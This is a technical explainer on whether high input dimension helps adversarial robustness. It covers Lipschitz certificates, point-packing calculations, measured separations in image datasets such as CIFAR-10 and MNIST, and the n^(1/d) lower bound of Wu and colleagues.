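# The blessing of dimensionality in adversarial robustness: does more room between data points make smooth classifiers easier to obtain?

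## What is the claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

Neural networks can misclassify an image when someone alters it by an amount too small for a person to see. Images have many coordinates (150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels), and researchers disagree about whether this contributes to the problem or could help solve it. The hopeful view, called the "blessing of dimensionality", is that data points with more coordinates can lie further apart, so a function fitted to them can change more slowly from one to the next. A small change to an image is then less likely to alter its classification.

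The phrase "blessing of dimensionality" in this sense comes from *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023, at the machine-learning conference ICML), where it heads a short paragraph on what the paper's theorem about the steepness of fitted functions implies for high-dimensional inputs. Peng and Yang (2026) adopted the phrase in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* for a related effect in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Both papers reasonably present the effect as counterintuitive, since the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) collects several results according to which attacks get easier as dimension grows.

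### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, when the model had classified the original correctly. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class. In one demonstration, they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label several altered photographs "ostrich".

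Random changes do much less damage than carefully chosen ones. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a carefully chosen distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Robustness in this field therefore means resistance to the worst change within some limit.

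In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model: what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and which changes the attacker may make. In most of the work on dimension, the attacker wants any wrong answer, knows the model completely, and may make any change of size at most r, the attack radius. Carlini and colleagues concede that such threat models match real attacks poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

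Measuring the size of a change requires a rule, called a norm. A colour photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose one attacker shifts every number by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps, and another changes a single number from 0 to 1.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. It is about 0.031 for the faint change everywhere and 1 for the single altered number.
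- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. It is about 1.74 for the faint change everywhere (8/255 times the square root of 3,072) and again 1 for the single altered number.

So the two norms disagree about which attacker did more. For any change δ to an input with d coordinates,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

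and the gap between the two ends widens with d. A claim about dimension that leaves out the norm is therefore close to meaningless.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that no change within a set radius can make it misclassify. They use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the most common choice for CIFAR-10. Nobody can search every allowed change, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could succeed on more images. Even by this measure, Salvatore and colleagues judge networks to be nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work.

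The definition of an adversarial example also matters for the theorems. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. Write f for the classifier, c for the true label, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. An adversarial example can be a change of prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x), an error at the altered input, f(x′) ≠ c(x′), or a prediction that differs from the original's true label, f(x′) ≠ c(x). These definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter what the image shows. But a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the second definition, because it makes no errors, while its prediction can still change between x and x′ if the true label does.

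### What a small Lipschitz constant guarantees

Suppose a classifier computes a number f(x) from the input and answers "cat" if the number is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The function f is L-Lipschitz, for a given norm, if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the output can change with the input. Now let f(x) be positive and let an attacker add a change δ. The output can fall by at most L times the size of δ, so

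$$f(x+\delta) \ge f(x) - L\,\|\delta\| .$$

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as the size of δ is less than f(x)/L, so no change smaller than that can flip the sign. With f(x) = 1 and L = 4, the answer is safe against every change of size below 0.25, whatever method the attacker uses. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states this as a proposition and proves it.

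Multiplying f by ten also multiplies L by ten but does not change the safe radius, so L is meaningful only relative to the scale of the output. Theorems in this area usually fix the labels between −1 and 1. The radius is measured in the same norm as L. A function with L = 1 in the ℓ2 norm can have a constant as large as √d in the ℓ∞ norm, which is about 55 for the small photograph above.

Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small bound on L rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that any exist. Because a network applies its layers in sequence, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For the eight main layers of AlexNet, they found bounds between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to roughly 790,000. With that bound, an output of 1 would be provably safe only against input changes of up to about a millionth.

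The true constant may be far lower, because the product assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Even the true constant describes only the steepest place in the input space, which may be nowhere near the image in question. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* also proves a local version that depends only on the steepness around x. L can therefore certify that a classifier is robust, but a large L is weak evidence that it is fragile.

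### Interpolation, noise and two kinds of dimension

The claim about room between data points concerns functions fitted to n training points. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, and large networks often come close to it. But labels contain mistakes, and Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is wrong or mislabelled.

The usual model of this is y = g(x) + z, where g is the true function and z is random noise. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label once the input is known, averaged over inputs. Suppose the correct label is always +1 or −1 and an annotator flips it 5% of the time. The average label at a "+1" input is then 0.9, and the variance around it is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Even a function that predicts the average label at every input would have a mean squared error of about 0.19 on the training labels. A function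 with a training error of at most σ² − ε, for some positive ε, fits below the noise level, which means it has fit some of the annotator's errors as well as the pattern. Interpolation is the extreme case, with an error of zero.

Theorists assume noise for a technical reason, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021) explain in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Without noise, the true function might itself be smooth and fit the data perfectly, and then nobody could prove that a good fit has to be steep. Noise also affects robustness more directly, because one mislabelled cat among correctly labelled cats forces an interpolating function to swing from +1 to −1 and back over a short distance.

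"Dimension" has two meanings here. The ambient dimension d is the number of coordinates in an input, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of directions in which the data actually vary. Most lists of 3,072 numbers look like static when displayed as images, and photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the space. Salvatore and colleagues estimate k at about 20 for each CIFAR-10 class by comparing each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. This method underestimates k unless the sample is enormous, so the figure is rough. Bubeck and Sellke cite similar estimates from other work, slightly above 10 for the handwritten digits of MNIST (784 pixels) and about 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

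The dimensions d and k can change independently, so anyone who says that higher dimension helps has to specify which one increased. For example, replacing every pixel of an image with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels multiplies d by four and leaves k unchanged.

### The two opposed arguments

The argument for the blessing is that crowded points can force a function to be steep, and extra dimensions leave more room between points. If two training points with labels +1 and −1 lie at distance s, a function that fits both must change by 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/s. A thousand points on a line of length 2 cannot all be more than about 0.002 apart, and if neighbours carry opposite labels, any function that fits them must be very steep. In a hundred-dimensional ball of the same width, a thousand points can be much further apart, so the flattest function that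 fits them can be much flatter. By the guarantee above, a flatter function with the same outputs withstands larger changes to its input.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the first full statement of the opposing argument, that more dimensions help the attacker. A linear model multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change every coordinate by r can move each one up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the effects add. If the weights have average magnitude m, the output shifts by r·m·d. The image looks the same because each coordinate moves by only r, but the shift grows in proportion to d as long as m stays the same. The paper also showed that a similar attack works on deep networks. A change of 0.007 per coordinate, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record,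 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. Wu and colleagues accept that more pixels give the attacker more to work with, but argue that the extra room between data points helps the defender.

These arguments do not contradict each other, because they keep different things constant. The argument from crowding fixes the number of points and concerns the flattest function that could fit them. The argument from many small changes starts with a given function, whose weights have a fixed typical size, and concerns how far an attacker can push its output. A very flat function might exist for a dataset while the network actually trained on it is steep in thousands of directions at once.

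### Four questions in one phrase

The claim that high dimension makes robust classifiers easier to obtain combines four questions, and answering one settles little about the others.

Whether a smooth function through the training points exists depends only on the points' positions and labels, not on the model or learning procedure. The theorem of Wu and colleagues addresses this question by giving a lower bound on L. A lower bound that falls as d rises rules out fewer values of L, but it doesn't prove that a function with any of the remaining values exists.

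The size of the model also matters, because a function can exist even if a network with p adjustable parameters cannot represent it. Bubeck and Sellke study the trade-off between p and L, and dimension affects that trade-off differently from how it affects whether the function exists.

Whether the function is right on new inputs is a separate matter again, because the Lipschitz guarantee protects wrong answers just as well as right ones. A constant function has L = 0. No attacker can ever change its answer, and it is useless. Less trivially, picture a function that equals the correct label at each training point and drops to zero a short way off in every direction. It interpolates, it may be quite smooth, and on nearly all new inputs it gives no answer. The quantity that catches this failure is the adversarial risk, the expected error on a new input after the worst change of size at most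 r. Peng and Yang define it for regression as

$$R_r = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\big[\hat f(x') - f^*(x)\big]^2 ,$$

where f̂ is the fitted function, f* is the true one, and the average runs over both the training sample and the new input x. Bubeck and Sellke, whose theorem relates training error to L, described the interplay of those two with robust error on new inputs as an open problem.

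The last question is whether training finds the smooth function, assuming that it exists, fits inside the network and is accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished early on between what a network can represent and what training finds. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate essentially any function if the layer is wide enough, including functions that stay constant near every training point, but this does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find one. Ordinary training lowers the error at the training points themselves, and two networks with the same training error can behave very differently a tiny distance from those points.

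## How far apart do data points lie in high dimension, and how smooth can a fit be?

The dimension d affects whether a smooth fit exists only by limiting how far apart the training points can be. We can therefore first calculate how the Lipschitz constant L depends on the separation s between points, and then how s depends on d. Whether real images are as far apart as high dimension allows has to be measured.

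### The flattest function through the points

Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let s be the distance between the two closest training points with opposite labels. The bound from the crowding argument, that L is at least 2/s, is exact for any number of points and any way of measuring distance, as von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, prove. One function that attains it is the McShane extension:

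$$f(x) = \min_i \big( y_i + L\,\|x - x_i\| \big), \qquad L = 2/s .$$

A cone stands on its tip at each training point, with the tip at the height of the label and sides that rise with slope L. The value of f at x is the height of the lowest cone at x.

- The slope is never more than L. Moving x by a distance t changes the height of every cone by at most L·t, so the height of the lowest cone also changes by at most L·t.
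- The function fits every label. At a training point, that point's own cone has exactly the height of its label. Another cone could be lower only if it stood on a −1 point, the training point had label +1, and the two were less than 2/L = s apart. No opposite pair is that close.

Since f is 1 or −1 at each training point, the safe radius there is 1/L, or s/2. No classifier can have a larger safe radius at both points of the closest oppositely labeled pair, because their midpoint lies s/2 from each and can have only one label.

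The smallest possible L does little to determine the function's values away from the training points. The McShane extension is positive everywhere except within s/2 of a −1 training point, because the cones on the +1 points never drop below 1. Its mirror image, the maximum over i of y_i − L·‖x − x_i‖, is negative everywhere except within s/2 of a +1 point. Von Luxburg and Bousquet show that every function with this L that matches the training labels lies between these two, and that the average of the two has the same sign as the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. The two extensions and their average have the same L and the same safe radius at the training points, but they can disagree on nearly every new input.

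With more than two classes, a network usually computes one score per class and picks the highest. In their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) consider networks with a known Lipschitz constant L and give the safe radius in the ℓ2 norm as the highest score's lead over the second highest, divided by √2·L. They warn that a network with L = 1 can still be useless if it wasn't trained to produce large leads, because its guaranteed radii are then correct but close to zero. An exact fit to labels of −1 and +1 avoids this problem at the training points.

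### How many points fit in a ball

To find how large s can be, suppose the n training points can lie anywhere in a ball of radius 1 and their labels could be anything. Then every pair has to be far apart, so s here is the smallest distance between any two points.

Place points in the ball one at a time, each at a distance of at least s from all the earlier ones, until there is no room for another. Every spot in the ball is now within s of some point. So if there are N points, N balls of radius s cover the unit ball. Each of them has s^d times the volume of the unit ball, which gives

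$$N s^d \ge 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \ge s^{-d} .$$

Setting s = n^(−1/d) makes the right-hand side equal to n. The unit ball can therefore hold n points that are all at least n^(−1/d) apart, and some function with L = 2·n^(1/d) fits them whatever their labels. The values for n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, are as follows.

| Dimension d | Guaranteed distance s | Sufficient L = 2/s |
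|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0045 | 447 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 0.996 | 2.0 |

Almost all of the reduction in L comes at low dimension. Going from 2 to 10 dimensions divides L by about 76, while going from 100 to 3,072 reduces it by only about 10%. The distance n^(−1/d) equals e^(−(ln n)/d), and ln n is about 10.8 for n = 50,000. Once d is well above 10.8, the exponent is close to zero and the distance is close to 1. By this calculation, a photograph with 150,528 coordinates has practically no advantage over one with 3,072.

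The table gives guaranteed values of s, and a better arrangement of the points might achieve larger ones. In two dimensions, balls of radius s/2 around the points cannot overlap, so comparing their total area with the available area limits s to about 0.009, only twice the guaranteed value. In high dimension the limit is √2, or about 1.41, for the ℓ2 norm. At most d + 1 vectors can all be more than 90 degrees apart, so among 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions some pair must be within 90 degrees, and two such points in the unit ball are at most √2 apart. For the least favourable labels, the best possible L at d = 3,072 therefore lies between 1.41 and 2.0.

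The volume argument works in every norm, but the limit depends on the norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the "ball" of radius 1 is a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1, and any two of its corners are 2 apart. A 16-dimensional cube has 65,536 corners, so all 50,000 points can lie 2 apart, the largest distance the cube allows, which gives L = 1. Adding dimensions cannot move them further apart.

### Chosen points and random points

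Nobody arranges training data for maximum spacing. If n points fall at random in the ball, they form about n²/2 pairs, and each pair is closer than s with probability at most s^d. The expected number of pairs closer than s is therefore at most n²·s^d/2. This bound falls to about one when s is near n^(−2/d), which in a fixed low dimension is roughly the distance between the closest pair.

The difference between random and well-placed points is large when d is small. Among 50,000 random points in two dimensions, the closest pair is around 0.00002 apart, compared with 0.0045 for well-placed points, and a function that fits opposite labels on that random pair needs an L of around 100,000. In ten dimensions, the closest random pair is about 0.11 apart and L is about 17, compared with an L of 5.9 for well-placed points. Random points need twice as many dimensions as well-placed ones to get the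 same guaranteed distance. The difference matters much less at d = 100, where the closest random pair is already about n^(−2/d) = 0.81 apart.

In very high dimension, n^(−2/d) underestimates the distance between the closest points. The squared distance between two random points on the surface of the unit ball is 2 − 2x·x′, where x·x′ is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The inner product averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.018 at d = 3,072. So nearly all pairs lie about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Even the closest of the 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 points should be about 1.33 apart, so a function with L ≈ 1.5 can fit any labels.

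Bubeck and Sellke use this fact to show that a smooth fit can exist. If n grows no faster than a fixed power of d, all the points on the sphere are at least 1 apart, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d. A function whose L does not grow with n or d can then fit any labels, although representing it may take many parameters. They also note that projecting the points onto far fewer dimensions shrinks all the distances by a similar factor, if at least order log n dimensions remain. The packing calculation gives the same threshold, beyond which extra dimensions do little to move the points further apart.

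Both calculations assume that the points spread out in all d directions. If they vary in only k directions, k replaces d. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that k is about 20 for a CIFAR-10 class, though the estimate is rough. With k = 20, the guaranteed distance is 0.58 for chosen points and about 0.34 for random ones, which gives L values of 3.4 and 5.9. These values are worse than those in the table's last row but still far better than those in two dimensions.

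For data sets that are large compared with their dimension, Wu and colleagues propose adding extra coordinates to scatter the data in a higher-dimensional space. This can help only if the new coordinates differ between points that were close before. Adding a column of zeros raises d but leaves every distance unchanged, so the distinction between d and k matters here too.

### Distances between real images

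Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether images with different labels are far apart. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels). For every training and test image, they searched exhaustively for the nearest training image with a different label, in the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column below is half of the training distance, the largest radius at which a classifier could be safe at every training point.

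| Data set | Attack radius r | Closest training pair, s | Closest test–training pair | s/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In all four cases s/2 is larger than the attack radius. The two are closest for SVHN, where s/2 is about one and a half times the radius. The radius for Restricted ImageNet is very small, but s/2 would also exceed a radius of 0.031. For MNIST, s/2 would slightly exceed 0.3, another common choice of radius.

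These are distances between the closest pairs, and most images are farther from any image with a different label. In CIFAR-10 the average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image is 0.479, more than twice the minimum. A single close pair therefore determines 2/s for the whole data set, even if a much flatter function would fit the data almost everywhere else.

From separation, Yang and colleagues derive the existence of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. For two classes their function is

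$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, X^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, X^+)}{s},$$

where X⁺ and X⁻ are the two classes and each distance is to the nearest member. Von Luxburg and Bousquet had used the same formula for training points. Yang and colleagues let X⁺ and X⁻ contain every input that each class could ever produce, so the result extends to new images if the classes themselves are separated. A finite sample cannot establish that, as they acknowledge. The distances from test images to training images are encouraging, but the next ten thousand photographs could include a closer pair.

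Networks can represent such functions, at least for these data sets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* describes ordinary architectures that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the test images. Under attack at the radii above, these networks classified 99.98% of test images correctly on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. These accuracies don't measure performance on new images, but the aim was only to show that a suitable network exists. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) explicitly constructs a network whose units compute ℓ∞ distances. With two layers and a number of hidden units proportional to n, it can reproduce a nearest-neighbour rule and is provably robust on separated data.

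*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), an earlier paper, also supports the claim of separation. It estimates the smallest error that any classifier could achieve under attack when distinguishing two classes. For CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, this minimum rises above zero only at radii beyond 0.2. It is unsurprising that this is higher than the 0.11 in the table, because the calculation involves two classes instead of ten, and one close pair among thousands of images would hardly change the average error.

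Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured distances in several norms, after removing duplicates and corrupted images. They used 10,000 images from each collection, except for Tiny ImageNet, where they used 98,139. The smallest distances between images of different classes were:

| Data set | Dimension d | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Smallest ℓ2 distance |
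|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.88 | 3.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 0.36 | 2.00 |
| German traffic signs | 3,072 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.27 | 3.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 0.27 | 5.24 |

Dimension is a poor predictor of these minima. The traffic signs and CIFAR-10 have the same d and the same number of images, yet the closest pair is about four times further apart in CIFAR-10, in both norms. MNIST has the fewest coordinates but by far the largest minimum ℓ∞ distance, because its pixels are mostly near-black or near-white, and images of two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is near-black in one and near-white in the other. Risse and colleagues look at the whole distribution of distances instead of the minimum, and find that dimension sets the scale in the ℓ2 norm, while the data sets differ widely in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 result is partly a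 matter of units. Pixel values between 0 and 1 allow ℓ2 distances of up to √d, so the region containing the images grows with d, whereas the packing calculation kept the radius at 1.

The distance of 3.61 can be compared with the packing bound after rescaling to a unit ball. The cube of all possible CIFAR-10 images fits in an ℓ2 ball of radius 27.7, so 3.61 becomes 0.13. The packing argument guarantees a separation of more than 0.99 for 10,000 points in 3,072 dimensions. By the n^(−2/d) formula, 10,000 random points would have a separation of 0.13 in about nine dimensions. The comparison is crude because photographs don't fill the cube evenly, but it suggests that real images use very little of the available space. They are still far enough apart for the usual attacks, which change an image only slightly.

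The measured distances also depend on the number of images. In CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.27 among the 10,000 images that Risse and colleagues used and 0.212 among all 50,000 training images. In MNIST, it was 0.88 among 10,000 images and 0.737 among 60,000. The packing argument predicts this decrease, but two measurements per data set are too few to estimate its rate.

### Duplicates and wrong labels

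If the same image appears twice with different labels, s is zero and no function can fit both labels, however steep it is. Yang and colleagues had to remove a few duplicates and other problem images for their results to hold. SVHN contained one image labelled "one" in one place and "five" in another, and a clearly mislabelled image close to a correctly labelled one. In Restricted ImageNet, three images each appeared once as a cat and once as a dog. They also removed two other training images that were too noisy.

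Later checks found more duplicates with conflicting labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that 831 ImageNet training images exactly duplicate validation images, and the labels differ in every case. There are also many near-duplicates, such as several shots of one stereo set labeled "loudspeaker", "CD player" and "cassette player". *OCCAM* (2024) reports 8 duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 ImageNet images, 4 among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 from CIFAR-100 and none in CIFAR-10. *OCCAM*'s ImageNet count is probably too low for the full collection of more than a million images, because a sample reveals a duplicate only if it includes both copies.

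Near-duplicates with the same label do not reduce the separation between classes. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have a near-duplicate in the training set. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) used a broad definition that allows changes of zoom, colour and position, and found near-duplicates for about 800 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Most classifiers label between 99% and 100% of these images correctly, so nearly all of them presumably have the same label as their near-duplicate in the training set.

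A wrong label is more damaging, because it can give two close images of the same class different labels. Yang and colleagues tested the extreme case by giving every image a random label. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST, from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.094 to 0.012 on SVHN. On Restricted ImageNet it fell from 0.180 to zero, because the dataset contains duplicate images. So the separation in the earlier table exists partly because the closest images usually belong to the same class.

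Half of the CIFAR-10 figure of 0.125 is still about twice the usual attack radius, so some function fits completely meaningless labels and resists every attack of that size at every training point. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) did something similar in practice, though without aiming for a particular safe radius, when they trained a network with L at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels. Separation at this level is therefore a very weak requirement, and a data set can meet it without containing anything to learn. Separation also shrinks as the data set grows in a fixed dimension, and for noisy labels Wu and colleagues prove that L must then rise at least in proportion to n^(1/d).

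## What does the n^(1/d) lower bound on the Lipschitz constant prove?

A single close pair with opposite labels makes an exact fit steep. If the function may miss a few training points, it doesn't have to fit such pairs, so the smallest distance in the data no longer determines how steep it must be. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers these looser fits, since it applies to any function whose training error on noisy labels is below the noise level. They derive the blessing of dimensionality from this bound.

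### The theorem and its constants

Suppose that the n training pairs are independent draws from one distribution, that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in some norm, that the labels lie between −1 and 1, and that the noise level σ² is positive. The dimension d must be at least 3. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training data, every function with values between −1 and 1 and a training error of at most σ² − ε satisfies

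$$L \ge \frac{n^{1/d}}{K}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{8} - \frac12\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\eta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$K = 96 + \frac{96\sqrt{2\ln 2}}{d-2} + \frac{16\sqrt2}{n^{1/2-1/d}}\sqrt{\ln\!\left(\tfrac13 n^{1/d}+1\right)} .$$

For n = 50,000, K is about 215 when d = 3 and about 96 when d is in the thousands. The square root inside the brackets allows for an unlucky draw. At n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, this allowance is about 0.006, so the bound is positive only if ε exceeds about 0.05. The allowance becomes negligible for large samples, and L must then be at least of order ε·n^(1/d).

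The theorem holds for networks of any size and architecture, and for functions that no network computes, so adding parameters can't get around it. (A separate theorem in the same paper does depend on the parameter count p.) It also holds for every distribution of inputs in the ball.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from the gap between the training error and the expected error on new data. No function can predict the noise in a new label, so the expected squared error on a new pair is at least σ². If the training error is at most σ² − ε, the two errors differ by at least ε. The proof uses noise only in this step. With noiseless labels, σ² is zero and no function can have a training error below it, so no function meets the theorem's condition.

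A large gap is possible only if the class of functions is rich enough to fit accidents of the sample. Rademacher complexity measures this richness. Toss a fair coin for each training point to get random signs ξ₁, …, ξₙ, each +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class F whose values agree best with these signs, and average the agreement over all coin tosses:

$$R(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i f(x_i).$$

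A class containing one function has complexity 0, because a fixed function is uncorrelated with coin tosses on average. The class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 has complexity 1 if the training points are all different, because for any sequence of tosses, some function in the class matches every sign.

A standard result bounds the gap for every function in the class by twice the expected complexity of the squared errors, plus a term for the randomness of the sample. Because predictions and labels lie between −1 and 1, the squared error changes at most four times as fast as the prediction, so the complexity of the errors is at most four times that of the functions. A gap of ε therefore requires an expected complexity of at least ε/8, minus an eighth of the sampling term.

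It remains to bound the complexity of the class of L-Lipschitz functions. Wu and colleagues count how many such functions differ by more than some tolerance u:

- Cover the inputs with small balls of radius u/(2L). Within one of them, a function differs from its value at the centre by at most u/2. At most (12L/u)^d balls are enough.
- Record the function's rounded value at the centre of one ball. The value at an overlapping ball can't be very different, so it takes only a choice between "up" and "down" to record the next one, and so on through all the balls.

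The number of distinguishable functions is thus at most about 2 raised to the power (12L/u)^d. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) redoes this count with five options per ball instead of two, which changes only the constants. Dudley's integral combines the counts for all tolerances u into a bound of K·L·n^(−1/d) on the complexity.

We can understand this rate by dividing the ball into n cells, each about n^(−1/d) wide and containing roughly one training point. An L-Lipschitz function can change by only about L·n^(−1/d) between neighbouring cells, so even if it follows the random signs from cell to cell, its agreement with them is only about that size. Since the agreement has to reach ε/8, L must be at least ε·n^(1/d)/(8K), apart from the allowance.

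More and colleagues also repeat the argument with errors under attack in place of ordinary errors. They conclude that the order n^(1/d) stays the same for the class as a whole but changes for functions whose error under attack is small. For an exact fit and a fixed attack radius r, their lower bound for these functions levels off near σ/r as n grows. But these functions also fit the ordinary training labels below the noise level, so Wu and colleagues' theorem still applies, and L must still grow like n^(1/d). The new bound is therefore weaker than the original one when n is large.

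### The curse of big data and the blessing of dimensionality

The lower bound rises with n because more training points in the same ball are closer together. Wu and colleagues call this the "curse of big data". The bound falls with d, which is their blessing of dimensionality. They present both effects as challenges to the common beliefs that more data and lower-dimensional inputs make models more robust.

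The theorem rules out fits of bounded steepness only when the sample size grows faster than exponentially in the dimension, because n^(1/d) equals e^((ln n)/d), which stays bounded as long as ln n grows no faster than d. A thousand times as much data multiplies the bound by about 10 in three dimensions but raises it by only about 0.2% in 3,072 dimensions.

The curse affects only methods that fit the noise. Peng and Yang, who call a similar effect the "curse of sample size", simulated this with one-dimensional inputs between −2 and 2 and an attacker who could move each input by 0.1. In one of their three test cases, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 points raised the error under attack from 1.23 to 2.25 for a method that interpolates the labels, and lowered it from 0.19 to 0.12 for a smoothing method that doesn't. The theorem is therefore compatible with the belief that more data helps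 robustness, as long as the learner doesn't fit the noise.

### How much the bound rules out

The theorem's bound is very weak at realistic sample sizes. The table below gives the bound for n = 50,000, without the allowance for the draw. It also gives 2·n^(1/d), the value of L that the packing argument shows is sufficient for well-placed points with any labels.

| Dimension d | Lower bound on L | Sufficient L for well-placed points |
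|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.021ε | 74 |
| 10 | 0.0033ε | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.0014ε | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 0.0013ε | 2.0 |

Two points in a ball of radius 1 are at most 2 apart. If one has label +1 and the other −1, any function that fits both has L of at least 1, whatever the dimension. Since ε can't be larger than 1, every lower bound in the table is below this trivial one, and the bound in the last row is at least 750 times smaller.

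The theorem also covers inexact fits. This trivial bound doesn't apply to them, but a slightly longer argument does. Across a ball of diameter 2, the values of f differ by at most 2L, so f is always within L of some constant. The mean squared distance between the labels and any constant is at least the variance of the labels, which in a large sample is at least about σ². The square root of the training error is therefore at least about σ − L. Fitting below the noise level then requires L to be at least σ − √(σ² − ε), which is at least ε/2. Wu and colleagues' bound exceeds ε/2 only when n^(1/d) is greater than 4K, which requires about 600 million training points in three dimensions and more than 10²⁶ in ten.

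Tighter constants would not make the bound useful in high dimensions, because the factor that depends on n and d is almost 1. At d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.0035. The theorem is informative about how fast L must grow as n increases with d small and fixed.

The fall in the lower bound from one row to the next also doesn't show that the smallest attainable L falls. The bound has to hold for every distribution in the ball, including the one that is easiest to fit. A ball in more dimensions contains all the old data sets, placed on a slice through it, as well as new ones that are more spread out and therefore easier to fit. These new data sets weaken the bound, even though the old ones are exactly as hard as before. Showing that L can fall requires an upper bound.

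### Whether some function reaches the bound

Wu and colleagues give an upper bound in a second theorem. They state that for any distribution supported on the unit ball, there are n training points at least n^(−1/d) apart, and that a function with L of at most 2·n^(1/d) fits them whatever their labels. They prove this by packing points into the ball and interpolating linearly between neighbouring training points.

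The packing uses the entire ball, so the theorem fails for distributions that occupy only part of it. For data on a line segment of length 2 in 100 dimensions, the theorem implies that 100 points can all be at least 100^(−1/100) ≈ 0.95 apart, so L ≈ 2.1 is enough to fit them. But only three points on the segment can be that far apart. If 100 points are evenly spaced along it, neighbours are 0.02 apart and alternating labels require L = 99. The theorem is correct for distributions whose support is the full ball, but even then it only shows that suitable points exist, and a random sample may be spaced quite differently.

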